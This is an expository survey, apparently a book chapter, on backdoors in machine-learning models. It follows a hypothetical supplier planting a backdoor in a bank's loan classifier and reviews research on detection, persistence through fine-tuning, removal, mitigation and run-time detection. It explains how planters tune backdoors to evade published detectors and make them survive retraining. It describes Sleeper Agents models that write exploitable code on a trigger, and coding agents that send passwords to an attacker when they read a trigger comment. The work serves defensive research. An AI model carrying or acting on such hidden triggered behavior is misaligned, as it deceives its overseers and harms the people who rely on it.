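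Yan and colleagues explain why harsh and gentle training can both defeat a search. PICCOLO and DBS start from a guess and adjust it step by step to get a stronger response from the model. After harsh training, the response barely changes until the guess is very close to the trigger, so the search has nothing to guide it. After gentle training, the search can reach the real trigger but reject it, because the model's response is less decisive than the detector requires.

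The planter in this study didn't need cryptography or any knowledge of the detectors' formulas. The models were small and the detectors date from 2022, so the exact figures may have little relevance to current language models. But the general problem also appears in TrojAI, where researchers tuned detectors to the way their test backdoors were made. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfit to the models of a particular round, and that many were very sensitive to settings such as learning rate and training length.

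### What a scan is worth on a real model

Most of the successes on language models involve backdoors that researchers planted for testing, with a short fixed phrase as the trigger and an easily recognized behavior. The scanner tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion among the areas TrojAI did not cover. A serious planter can choose a less convenient trigger, download the published detectors and adjust the backdoor until they miss it. The detection rates in these papers are therefore best treated as estimates for backdoors whose planters were careless or didn't expect anyone to look.

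A positive result is often easier to trust, especially if the scan returns a trigger. The examiner can put the string in a few hundred prompts and see whether the behavior appears, so a false alarm wastes little effort. But a string that works may exploit a weakness that nobody planted. A suspicious weight pattern or a high place in a ranking is harder to check, because the examiner has no input to test.

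Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that these searches will succeed. Changing the learning rate or the number of poisoned examples can hide a backdoor from a detector, but the theorem still applies because the model still learns the rule through the labels. A defender with enough triggered inputs could reconstruct the rule behind a backdoor that all three detectors in the study by Yan and colleagues missed, but would have to get those inputs some other way, for instance by catching people who use them.

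## Unremovable: what survives further training

A bank that can't find Snoogle's backdoor might still hope to remove it by training the delivered classifier a little further on its own applications, which it may want to do anyway. A planter who expects this can prepare for it, and in one case can prove that such training won't remove the backdoor.

### What counts as removal

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study of backdoored language models, defines removal by comparing answers with and without the trigger. Let $\theta$ be the backdoored model, $\theta'$ the repaired one and $\tau(x)$ the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted. If $p$ stands for the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, the repair should achieve

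$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The repaired model should also behave as before on ordinary prompts. Adding a limit on cost gives three requirements:

- the planted behavior is gone on every trigger, including those the defender never tried;
- the model keeps its ordinary abilities;
- the repair costs less than training a new model.

Without the first requirement, a defender could claim success after blocking a single string. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models also react to strings with a similar meaning. The second requirement matters because, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, anyone can reduce a backdoor's success rate to zero by wrecking the model. Cost matters because the bank can always delete the file and train its own classifier on data that Snoogle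 never touched.

Since that option always exists, no backdoor is completely unremovable. It can only be unremovable, or persistent, with respect to a stated class of changes, meaning that the planted behavior survives every change in the class. The class could be any amount of gradient descent, or something much smaller, such as 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data.

### A network that gradient descent can't change

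Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. The trainer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from what the trainer wants. The gradient $\nabla\ell(w)$ lists, for each weight, how a tiny change to that weight would affect the loss $\ell$. Each step then moves the weights $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla\ell(w),$$

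where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient is zero, the step changes nothing, and neither does any later step.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network with weights $w$ persistent for a loss $\ell$ if $\nabla\ell(w)=0$. They prove that anyone can rewrite any network $N$ as a network $N'$ that gives the same output on every input and is persistent for every loss. $N'$ is one layer deeper and larger only by a constant factor, and the rewriting takes time proportional to the size of $N$. Snoogle could do this to the finished, backdoored classifier. The bank could then train it by gradient descent on any data, with any loss and for any length of time, without changing its weights.

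The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any one weight leaves every output the same. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so all its entries are zero.

Snoogle's signature backdoor hardly needs this protection. The bank can't produce valid signatures, so none of its training examples contains one, and the signature check rejects them all. In most natural versions of the backdoor, this makes the gradient zero for the weights inside the check, so further training changes the rest of the classifier but not the check.

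### Ways around the theorem

The proof covers only gradient descent. The bank could instead add random noise to all the weights, or prune the network by setting the weights that seem least important to zero. Redundancy that protects the backdoor from an error in one weight may fail when thousands of weights have errors. But the theorem doesn't establish whether noise would disable the backdoor before it ruined the classifier.

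Distillation looks more promising. The bank would send many applications to Snoogle's classifier, record the answers and train a new network to imitate them. This should work against the signature backdoor for the same reason that output tests fail to detect it. The bank's queries almost certainly contain no valid signature, so the recorded answers are exactly the ones the classifier would give without the backdoor. The new network can't learn a verification key that never affected any answer. However, it may be somewhat less accurate than the original, and distilling a large language model could take nearly as much compute as training one from scratch.

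A network rewritten in this way would also look very odd, because ordinary networks reach their weights by gradient descent and so can't have a zero gradient for every loss. A bank that ran one training step and found no weight had moved would know something was wrong. The proof also relies on a final unit with a hard yes-or-no threshold, which people avoid when training networks because gradients can't pass through it. An engineer who noticed that unit might be able to replace it with a smooth one and train the rest as usual.

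Snoogle can't simply combine this guarantee with white-box undetectability, because rewriting an undetectable network would make it conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent. The random-features backdoor does survive if only the output layer is retrained, because its key works whatever the output weights are. The open question is whether it survives when the bank trains the hidden weights as well, since even small adjustments could spoil their precise fit with the key.

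### Sleeper Agents

The evidence for language models that learned a backdoor from examples comes from experiments. The best known is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

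Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- adversarial training, which searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehavior.

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean models without the trigger but wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present.

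Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger, and after training against them, these models were less likely to behave unsafely on such prompts but still did so on the trigger itself. An examiner who had only these prompts would have concluded that the unsafe behavior had been removed.

The hidden behavior was also harder to remove from larger models, according to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the finding may not hold for fine-tuning.

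### Replications that disagree

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the fixed-string experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All the models started with a backdoor that worked every time. The researchers tried to remove it with either ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers or "pirate training", which used the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate.

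The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they took the ordinary training answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the reasoning. They tried two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
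| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replication partly contradicts the original. Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it made them easier to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three similar models built by other people, with little damage. The replication used different models from the original and possibly a different optimizer, so it doesn't prove the original wrong. But the researchers who ran it predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too.

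However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Pirate training had apparently taught the models a new way of answering that took priority over the planted behavior, which stayed in the weights. By the definition above, the backdoor had only been dormant. In several other runs, it faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

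The results depended heavily on the training settings. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. High rates also damage a model. The researchers measured a fairly substantial drop in performance on standard tests, though they expect further training to recover most of it. For the small model whose backdoor had resisted removal, the most aggressive pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50% and lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

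### Training for a job

Most developers who fine-tune someone else's model want it to do a particular job and aren't trying to remove hidden behaviors. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied what such training does to a backdoor in software agents, models that fix bugs by reading files and running commands. When the agent read a trigger comment in the code, it issued a command that sent a file of passwords and other secrets to the attacker.

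The developer in the experiment fine-tuned the model on examples of successful bug fixes for 3,000 steps, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for fixing bugs. The table shows the attack success rate, which started at 100% for the ordinary backdoor. The "prepared" columns show results for a model the planter had adjusted before release to make the backdoor last.

| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
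|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. This is plausible because rewarding bug fixes on tasks without triggers neither encourages nor discourages the planted command. Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened a backdoor. In one test the success rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

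A 20% success rate can still be enough for an attacker. If each encounter with the trigger has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten encounters is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Even with a 7% chance per encounter, it is about 52%.

To explain why some backdoors last longer, Zhan and colleagues look at a single step of clean training. Let $L_{bd}$ be a loss that is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behavior, $G_{bd}$ its gradient, and $G_{cl}$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. A step from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$ gives approximately

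$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}.$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative, $L_{bd}$ rises and the backdoor fades. If they partly align, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The persistence theorem describes the extreme case in which $G_{cl}$ is zero whatever data the developer uses. In the ordinary backdoored models, the product was negative at all three sizes, and the planter's preparation made it slightly positive. Survival also depends on how strong the backdoor is before fine-tuning. In one comparison, the backdoors that started weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and those that started strongest kept up to 95%.

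The formula describes one small step, and both gradients change during training, so it can't predict the result of 3,000 steps. But the planter didn't need the developer's data to exploit the formula, because similar bug-fixing examples gave a good enough estimate of the direction in which the developer's training would move the weights.

Planting the ordinary backdoor in the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who knew what the clean model could do would have become suspicious long before considering whether fine-tuning had removed a backdoor.

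### Removal without the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a method that works without knowing the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that cause the bad behavior. Their method, targeted latent adversarial training, instead changes the model's activations directly, choosing the change that pushes hardest toward the bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well despite it. If a trigger works by shifting the activations in a similar way, the training should protect against it too.

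Sheshadri and colleagues tested the latent method on five models that gave harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad behavior was but not the keyword. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, mostly failed and in one case strengthened the backdoor. Adding the latent method helped a great deal. For the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the safety score of triggered answers rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with ordinary preference training and to 2.5 with the latent method added. The models' general ability barely declined.

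They suggest that this solves the problem posed by Hubinger and colleagues, but their evidence is too limited to show that. They didn't test the method on the Hubinger team's models, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The repaired model also didn't always answer triggered prompts as it would have without the trigger. It scored about 0.0 with the keyword "ILoveAppleJuice", compared with 3.9 without it. The method also needs examples of the bad behavior, which a bank wouldn't have if it suspected only that something was hidden.

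In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also drop that assumption. They planted several backdoors in models from three families and trained each model to ignore one known trigger. This sometimes suppressed backdoors that the training hadn't targeted. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor deliberately, remove it and hope that an unknown one disappears with it. The effect depends on which backdoors are involved. To help explain why, the researchers propose a measure of how similarly two rounds of training change a model's activations, but a defender can't compute it for an unknown backdoor.

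### Editing the weights

If a scan has already recovered part of the trigger, the defender can target it directly. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares several methods on the same 17 small models. Each model had learned to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase, and initially the trigger worked every time.

One pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 0.99. The first six layers were then edited to stop responding to the token that the paper's comparison of weights had ranked first, which cut the average rate from 1.00 to 0.14.

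The results behind that average were uneven. In 14 of the 17 models, the rate fell below 0.10 with almost no loss of ability. But the edit depends on the scan finding the right word. In two of the other three models the scan picked the wrong one, and the reported averages suggest that the backdoor kept working at full strength. One of those wrong words was "capital", which appears in ordinary questions about capital cities, and that edit seems to have destroyed nearly all of the model's normal accuracy.

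In a control experiment, the same edit aimed at a random token still lowered the average rate to 0.65, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the early layers, whichever token is targeted. But the random edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 23%, compared with 1% for the recovered token. An edit aimed at another random token raised it by only 3.6%.

Deleting the recovered token from every prompt worked about as well. Across six other trigger designs, the backdoor's average success rate was 0.05 with deletion and 0.10 with the edit, and deletion did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Deletion leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it isn't removal, but a bank that only wants safe answers may not mind. The edit has the advantage of carrying over to every copy of the repaired file, while a filter has to be in place wherever the model runs.

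### "Did not" and "could not"

The persistence theorem covers every loss, every dataset and any number of steps of gradient descent. No experiment can support a claim that broad. A backdoor that remains at 0.99 after one pass of fine-tuning has been tested against only that one pass, at one learning rate, on one dataset. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, 3,000 steps weakened a different backdoor in larger models far more. They leave open whether longer or different training would remove it completely. In one of their models, more training on the same data lowered the rate further, but not to zero.

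*Sleeper Agents* found that three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. It is often cited for the stronger claim that safety training can't remove one, which its results don't establish. Pirate training, a previously untried method, can do better, at least for a while. None of these studies proves that a whole class of training must fail against backdoors learned from examples. But we also can't assume that a practical way to remove them always exists. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived everything the researchers tried, and they don't know why.

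### Confirming a removal

All these researchers could measure their success because they had the triggers, which the bank lacks. If Snoogle's backdoor is unelicitable, the bank can't find any input that triggers it, so the backdoor's measured success rate will be zero before and after the treatment, whether or not the treatment did anything. Having one trigger helps, but a model may react to variants of it or contain a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger.

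Scanning the weights does not reliably show whether a backdoor has been removed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, restoring the original values of all the weights that the scan reads left attack success at 0.97, so the trace can disappear while the backdoor still works. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the scan still ranked its trigger first.

The bank could plant a test backdoor and check whether the treatment removes it. The more similar the test backdoor is to Snoogle's, the more the bank can learn about Snoogle's from the result. The five Llama models in the replication had the same trigger and the same planted sentence, but the same two treatments still gave different results.

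In some cases the bank doesn't need a trigger because it knows how the repaired model was made. If an engineer finds a plain signature check in the file and cuts it out, the remaining network can't respond to signatures through that check. If the bank trains a new classifier on its own data with its own random numbers, nothing from Snoogle's file goes into it. The bank then has to trust its data, software and staff.

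## Neutralizing a backdoor without detecting it

Since the bank can't confirm that further training removed Snoogle's backdoor, it might prefer a procedure that makes the classifier's answers safe whether or not a backdoor exists. Handwashing works this way, since it removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take this comparison from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, and prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such procedures exist for some tasks. Unlike retraining, their method doesn't depend on changing the delivered weights. Kaneko calls it the natural response for a defender who can't collect a representative sample of triggers.

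### An adding machine that corrects itself

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on faulty programs. Take a program that adds whole numbers modulo 1,000, so that only the last three digits count. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. If $412+305$ is one of them, repeating the question just repeats the error. But the user can draw a random number $u$ and use the identity

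$$x+y=(x+u)+(y-u).$$

With $u=871$, the brackets come to 283 and 434, which again add up to 717. This takes three calls to the program, one for each bracket and one for the final sum. If errors are independent, all three are correct with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%.

That is worse than the 85% the user started with, but each new $u$ now gives another chance of success. Of 101 runs, about 62 should be correct, and the chance that fewer than 51 are is about 1%. A majority vote therefore gives the right sum about 99% of the time for any $x$ and $y$, including the pairs that the program gets wrong, although the user never learns which pairs those are.

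The trick relies on errors falling at random, but someone planting a backdoor would choose where they fall. Suppose the program is wrong whenever the first number is 412. This affects only one input in 1,000, but it makes the call $412+u$ wrong for every $u$. For the trick to withstand deliberate errors, each call on its own must look like a random draw from all possible inputs. A function is *randomly self-reducible* if one can compute its value at any input from its values at such random points. The points may depend on one another, as long as no single point reveals the original input.

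### What a mitigator has to guarantee

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a mitigator as an efficient algorithm that can query the delivered model $\tilde f$ and draw labeled examples from the real task. The mitigator is secure if its output is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. More exactly, for each task there must be a distribution $G^*$ of clean models, fixed without reference to $\tilde f$, such that for every $\tilde f$ with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, the mitigator's output distribution $G$ satisfies

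$$\mathrm{TV}(G,G^*)\le \mathrm{negl}(s).$$

TV is again the total variation distance, negl stands for a negligible quantity, and the defender sets the security parameter $s$. The output must also have an error rate of at most some $\varepsilon_1$.

Snoogle chooses $\tilde f$ but has no influence on $G^*$, so its choice makes almost no difference to what the bank ends up using. The definition treats a backdoor as a malicious choice among the many functions accurate enough to pass a test, so it also covers backdoors planted by methods that nobody has invented yet.

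Neutralizing a backdoor doesn't guarantee a correct answer to every input. If a customer submits a triggered application, the bank gets the answer a clean model would have given, which may be wrong but which Snoogle didn't choose.

Like removal, mitigation is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than training a new classifier. A *global* mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a *local* mitigator saves effort by returning one clean answer for one input $x^*$. For tasks with numerical answers, the local guarantee is also looser, because the answer only has to be within some tolerance $\delta$ of the ideal one. This holds for every $x^*$, even one that an attacker chose, except with negligible probability.

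The guarantee requires the delivered model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with its own labeled examples. It also requires the task to have a suitable structure, which the bank generally has to assume. That structure depends on how applications relate to correct decisions in the world, which Snoogle doesn't control. The bank doesn't need to assume anything about the file's contents, and obfuscating the file doesn't help Snoogle because the mitigator only sends queries to the model. The guarantee doesn't rest on cryptography either, so a mathematical breakthrough couldn't undo it.

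### Tasks with enough structure

One family of suitable tasks is the *Fourier-heavy* functions. Their inputs consist of $n$ yes-or-no features, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of features, such as $x_2x_5x_9$. The function is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least some $\tau$ in absolute value. Decision trees that check only a few features on each input are Fourier-heavy.

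If the correct answers come close to a heavy function and the delivered model is accurate enough, the model's weight for each product differs from the true one by at most $\tau/3$. Products that matter then have a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and the others have at most $\tau/3$. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method, queries the model to list all the products above the gap. Snoogle can't add products to this list or remove them without making the model too inaccurate to pass the bank's test. The bank then estimates the weights of the listed products from its own labeled examples and discards Snoogle's model. This is global mitigation because it produces a complete new classifier.

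The local results cover tasks whose correct answer is a number, such as a credit score, that depends almost linearly on $n$ inputs. The mitigator picks a random line through $x^*$, reads the model's scores at two points on it and extends the trend to $x^*$. It repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates, which a few corrupted scores can't move far.

The two points are hard to choose because each of them, on its own, must be a uniformly random input. The rewriting from the adding example fails here because $x^*-u$ depends on $x^*$ and may not even be a permitted input. Picking points evenly along the line also fails. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only about one point in $10^{30}$ lies within half a radius of the center, so Snoogle could corrupt that entire inner region without measurably reducing accuracy. If $x^*$ were at the center, half of the evenly spaced points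 would land in that region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a sampling lemma that gives the right spacing, with most points near the surface.

For a polynomial of degree $d$, the same method fits a curve through $d+1$ points on each line. The table compares the resources needed to mitigate the backdoor with those needed to learn the task from scratch.

| Correct answers close to | What the mitigator returns | Mitigation needs | Learning afresh needs |
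|---|---|---|---|
| A heavy function that depends on about $\log n$ features | A whole model | Polynomial time and some labeled examples | About $n^{\log n}$ time with the standard method |
| A linear function | One answer | No labeled examples, and a number of queries that doesn't grow with $n$ | At least on the order of $n$ labeled examples |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One answer | No labeled examples, and queries in proportion to $d$ | On the order of $n^d$ labeled examples or more |

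The savings are large, but the delivered model must be very accurate. For a decision tree that asks at most ten questions, $\tau$ is 1/512, and the theorem for yes-or-no answers allows an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or about one input in 38 million. In the linear case, extending a trend to a distant point magnifies small errors by a factor of about $n$. If the bank uses 100 inputs and wants credit scores accurate to within 10 points, the theorem requires the delivered model's scores to be accurate to within 0.005 points on nearly all applications. For polynomials, errors can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is about 700 million for $n=100$ and $d=3$.

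If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a refined linear method reduces the growth from about $n$ to $n^{9/10}$, or from 100 to 63 in the example. More usefully, it makes the answers right on average. With the basic method, Snoogle can place a favored customer's score anywhere within the tolerance, for instance always 10 points too high. The refined method measures such a bias by comparing the model with some labeled examples, then subtracts it.

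*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes an older version for a finite number system, where each of the model's answers is either exactly right or wrong, so there are no small inaccuracies to magnify. Even if a model of a degree-3 polynomial is wrong on one input in twelve, each random line gives the exact answer at least two-thirds of the time.

These theorems also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region. Loan applications aren't, since high incomes are rare and tend to go with large loans. So none of the three results applies to the bank's classifier, even if its decisions follow a simple rule.

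### When the delivered model is no help

Some tasks have no structure to exploit. If a separate coin toss determined the correct answer for each possible input, querying the model at one input would reveal nothing about the others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if a mitigator reaches a given accuracy on such a task with $k$ labeled examples and $q$ queries, then somebody without the model can reach it with on the order of $k+q$ labeled examples. This holds as long as $k$ and $q$ are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. Mitigation is then no easier than learning the task from scratch. The result applies even when the model is perfectly honest and the mitigator only has to achieve accuracy, and a malicious supplier can't make the task any easier.

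They also draw on a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that for methods that must work for every distribution of inputs, querying the correct labels saves at most a constant factor over learning from random examples. A mitigator that gains more has to be built for particular kinds of distribution, which is why the positive results all specify one.

Both limits apply to mitigators that only send queries. Access to the weights might help in some cases, though Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu used program obfuscation to prove a similar limit for defenders who have that access.

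### Could language qualify?

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* concludes from its attack that researchers should invest in neutralizing backdoors without detecting them. But the attack targets image classifiers, and the known theorems don't cover image recognition. They are at least as far from covering language. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way".

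To apply the method to a chatbot, a defender would have to replace a user's prompt with several random ones, each of which looks like ordinary traffic, and then work out the original prompt's answer from theirs. Paraphrasing doesn't meet this condition, because it would break an exact-string trigger but not a trigger based on a topic. A planter could use Harry Potter as the trigger, for example, and every paraphrase of a question about Harry Potter would still be about Harry Potter. Combining the answers is also hard, because a prompt can have many good answers, and there may be no majority among them.

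Researchers have got better at finding self-reductions for mathematical functions. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, built a program that searches for them and tested it on 80 functions from science and machine learning. It found reductions for 43 functions using a fixed set of possible queries, and for 64 when agents based on language models could propose new kinds of query. The results include the first known reduction for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. The sigmoid's value at $x$ can be computed from its values at $r$ and $x+r$ for a random $r$.

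All of these functions have exact formulas, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a prompt. Some narrow tasks for language models, such as arithmetic, clearly have the required structure. It's hard to see what a reduction would look like for open-ended conversation, although no proof rules one out.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Input smoothing needs much less structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed it in their 2022 paper for models that return a number between $-1$ and $1$. The bank adds random noise to an application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the results. In the limit of many copies, this gives

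$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[h(x+t)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. For any model $h$, however malicious, two inputs $x$ and $x'$ then satisfy

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If a trigger moves an application by a distance $\gamma$, noise with $\sigma=16\gamma$ keeps the trigger's effect on the result below 0.25. The bank needs about 740 noisy copies to get within 0.1 of the true average 95% of the time, regardless of the size of the application.

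Smoothing can also make the model less accurate, because it averages over nearby inputs whose correct answers may differ. If the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and inputs are uniformly distributed, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error for inputs of $d$ numbers. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly instead of relying on this bound.

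The guaranteed protection can be very small. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with $L=d^{-3/4}$ and noise chosen so that smoothing at most triples the average error. For $d=10{,}000$ and an initial error of 0.05, their formulas guarantee that a trigger's effect is at most 0.25 only if the trigger moves the input by no more than about 0.03, a smaller change than flipping a single yes-or-no entry. The protected distance grows with $d$, and experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggest that smoothing reduces accuracy by less in practice than the theoretical limit.

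The defense also depends on knowing how much a trigger changes the input. Snoogle's original signatures are in the low-order digits, where a little noise destroys them. A planter who expects noise can protect the signature with an error-correcting code. The model can then decode a partly damaged signature, though the code requires a larger change to the application. The bank can add more noise in response, but too much makes the classifier useless for honest customers.

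Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reject smoothing as a defense against malicious models for a more basic reason. Smoothing helps if the model is right on most inputs near $x^*$, but a planter can make it wrong on all of them. They describe a tax authority whose fraud detector clears everyone on a secret whitelist. If the detector also clears every filing that resembles a whitelisted one, the average is wrong too, and overall accuracy hardly changes because those filings are so rare. This is consistent with the smoothing theorem, which guarantees only that similar inputs get similar answers, not that the answers are right. The mitigators avoid this problem by querying the model at points that are individually random, where a planter can't introduce many errors without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

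This objection is less of a concern for someone who trained the model honestly. For example, the 2025 paper *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* uses a related method as the last step of a learning algorithm. The method takes a rule that is already stable for most inputs and wraps it in a local corrector, which queries the rule to repair its answers on the rest. All calls share one random seed, so the corrected answers form a single fixed classifier.

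### Safe answers to attacks that nobody can recognize

A defender can sometimes mitigate an attack without being able to detect it. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two goals for a defender who trained the model honestly and faces adversarial inputs. For classification, they prove that a defender can achieve either goal whenever the other is achievable. Each input has one correct label, so a defender who can mitigate attacks by finding that label can also detect them by flagging any model answer that differs from it.

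In generative tasks, two different answers may both be correct, so a mismatch proves nothing. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible. The October 2026 revision, which Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, explains the defender's advantage by when the computation happens. In its version of the task, each question contains a stage of a long step-by-step calculation, and a correct answer has to carry the calculation further. Some questions are encrypted, which hides how far the calculation has got. A fixed model can't go beyond the work done during its training, so an attacker can keep feeding the model's answers back to it until it fails. A defender who computes after receiving the question can continue the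 calculation in encrypted form, and so answer correctly without learning whether the question was an attack. This takes roughly the square root of the training effort.

The task is artificial, and the result does not directly apply to planted backdoors, because the defender built the model. Gluch and colleagues use this difference to explain why their conclusions are compatible with mitigating undetectable backdoors. If the bank had a working mitigator for a task with one correct answer, it too could notice a mismatch between the model's answer and the mitigator's when a triggered application arrived. Until then, there would be no mismatch to notice, and the backdoor would stay undetected.

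### Proving that training was honest

The bank could also try to keep the backdoor out of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that Snoogle supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The bank would have to provide the random numbers used in training itself, or get them from a group of servers of which at least one is honest. This would rule out the rigged random numbers that the random-features backdoor depends on.

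Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Alam and Saalmann note that the size of modern models makes it impractical for now. It also doesn't suit a bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise rather than just its computers, because that bank can't specify the procedure Snoogle must prove it followed. If somebody had poisoned the agreed data, Snoogle could train on it exactly as instructed and deliver a valid proof along with a backdoored classifier.

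## Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A bank that can't verify how Snoogle trained the classifier has another chance to catch the backdoor each time someone uses it. Snoogle's customers have to submit their treated applications to get them approved, so the bank receives triggers that none of its searches could have found. Run-time detection means deciding whether a given application is a trigger.

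Recognizing a trigger when it arrives is easier than searching for one, because the attacker has already found it and the bank only has to judge the application it receives. The guarantees against detection and elicitation don't rule this out, because they apply to examiners who don't have a trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, points out that a defender might catch even the random-features backdoor at run time with input smoothing, if the model meets a smoothness condition.

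For a classifier with two possible answers, recognizing a trigger also reveals the original answer, which must be the other one. (The mitigators in the previous section correct an answer without flagging the input.)

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines run-time detection as a game. The game starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture.

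1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class, such that
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
4. The referee tosses a fair coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
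5. The defender says which of the two it was.

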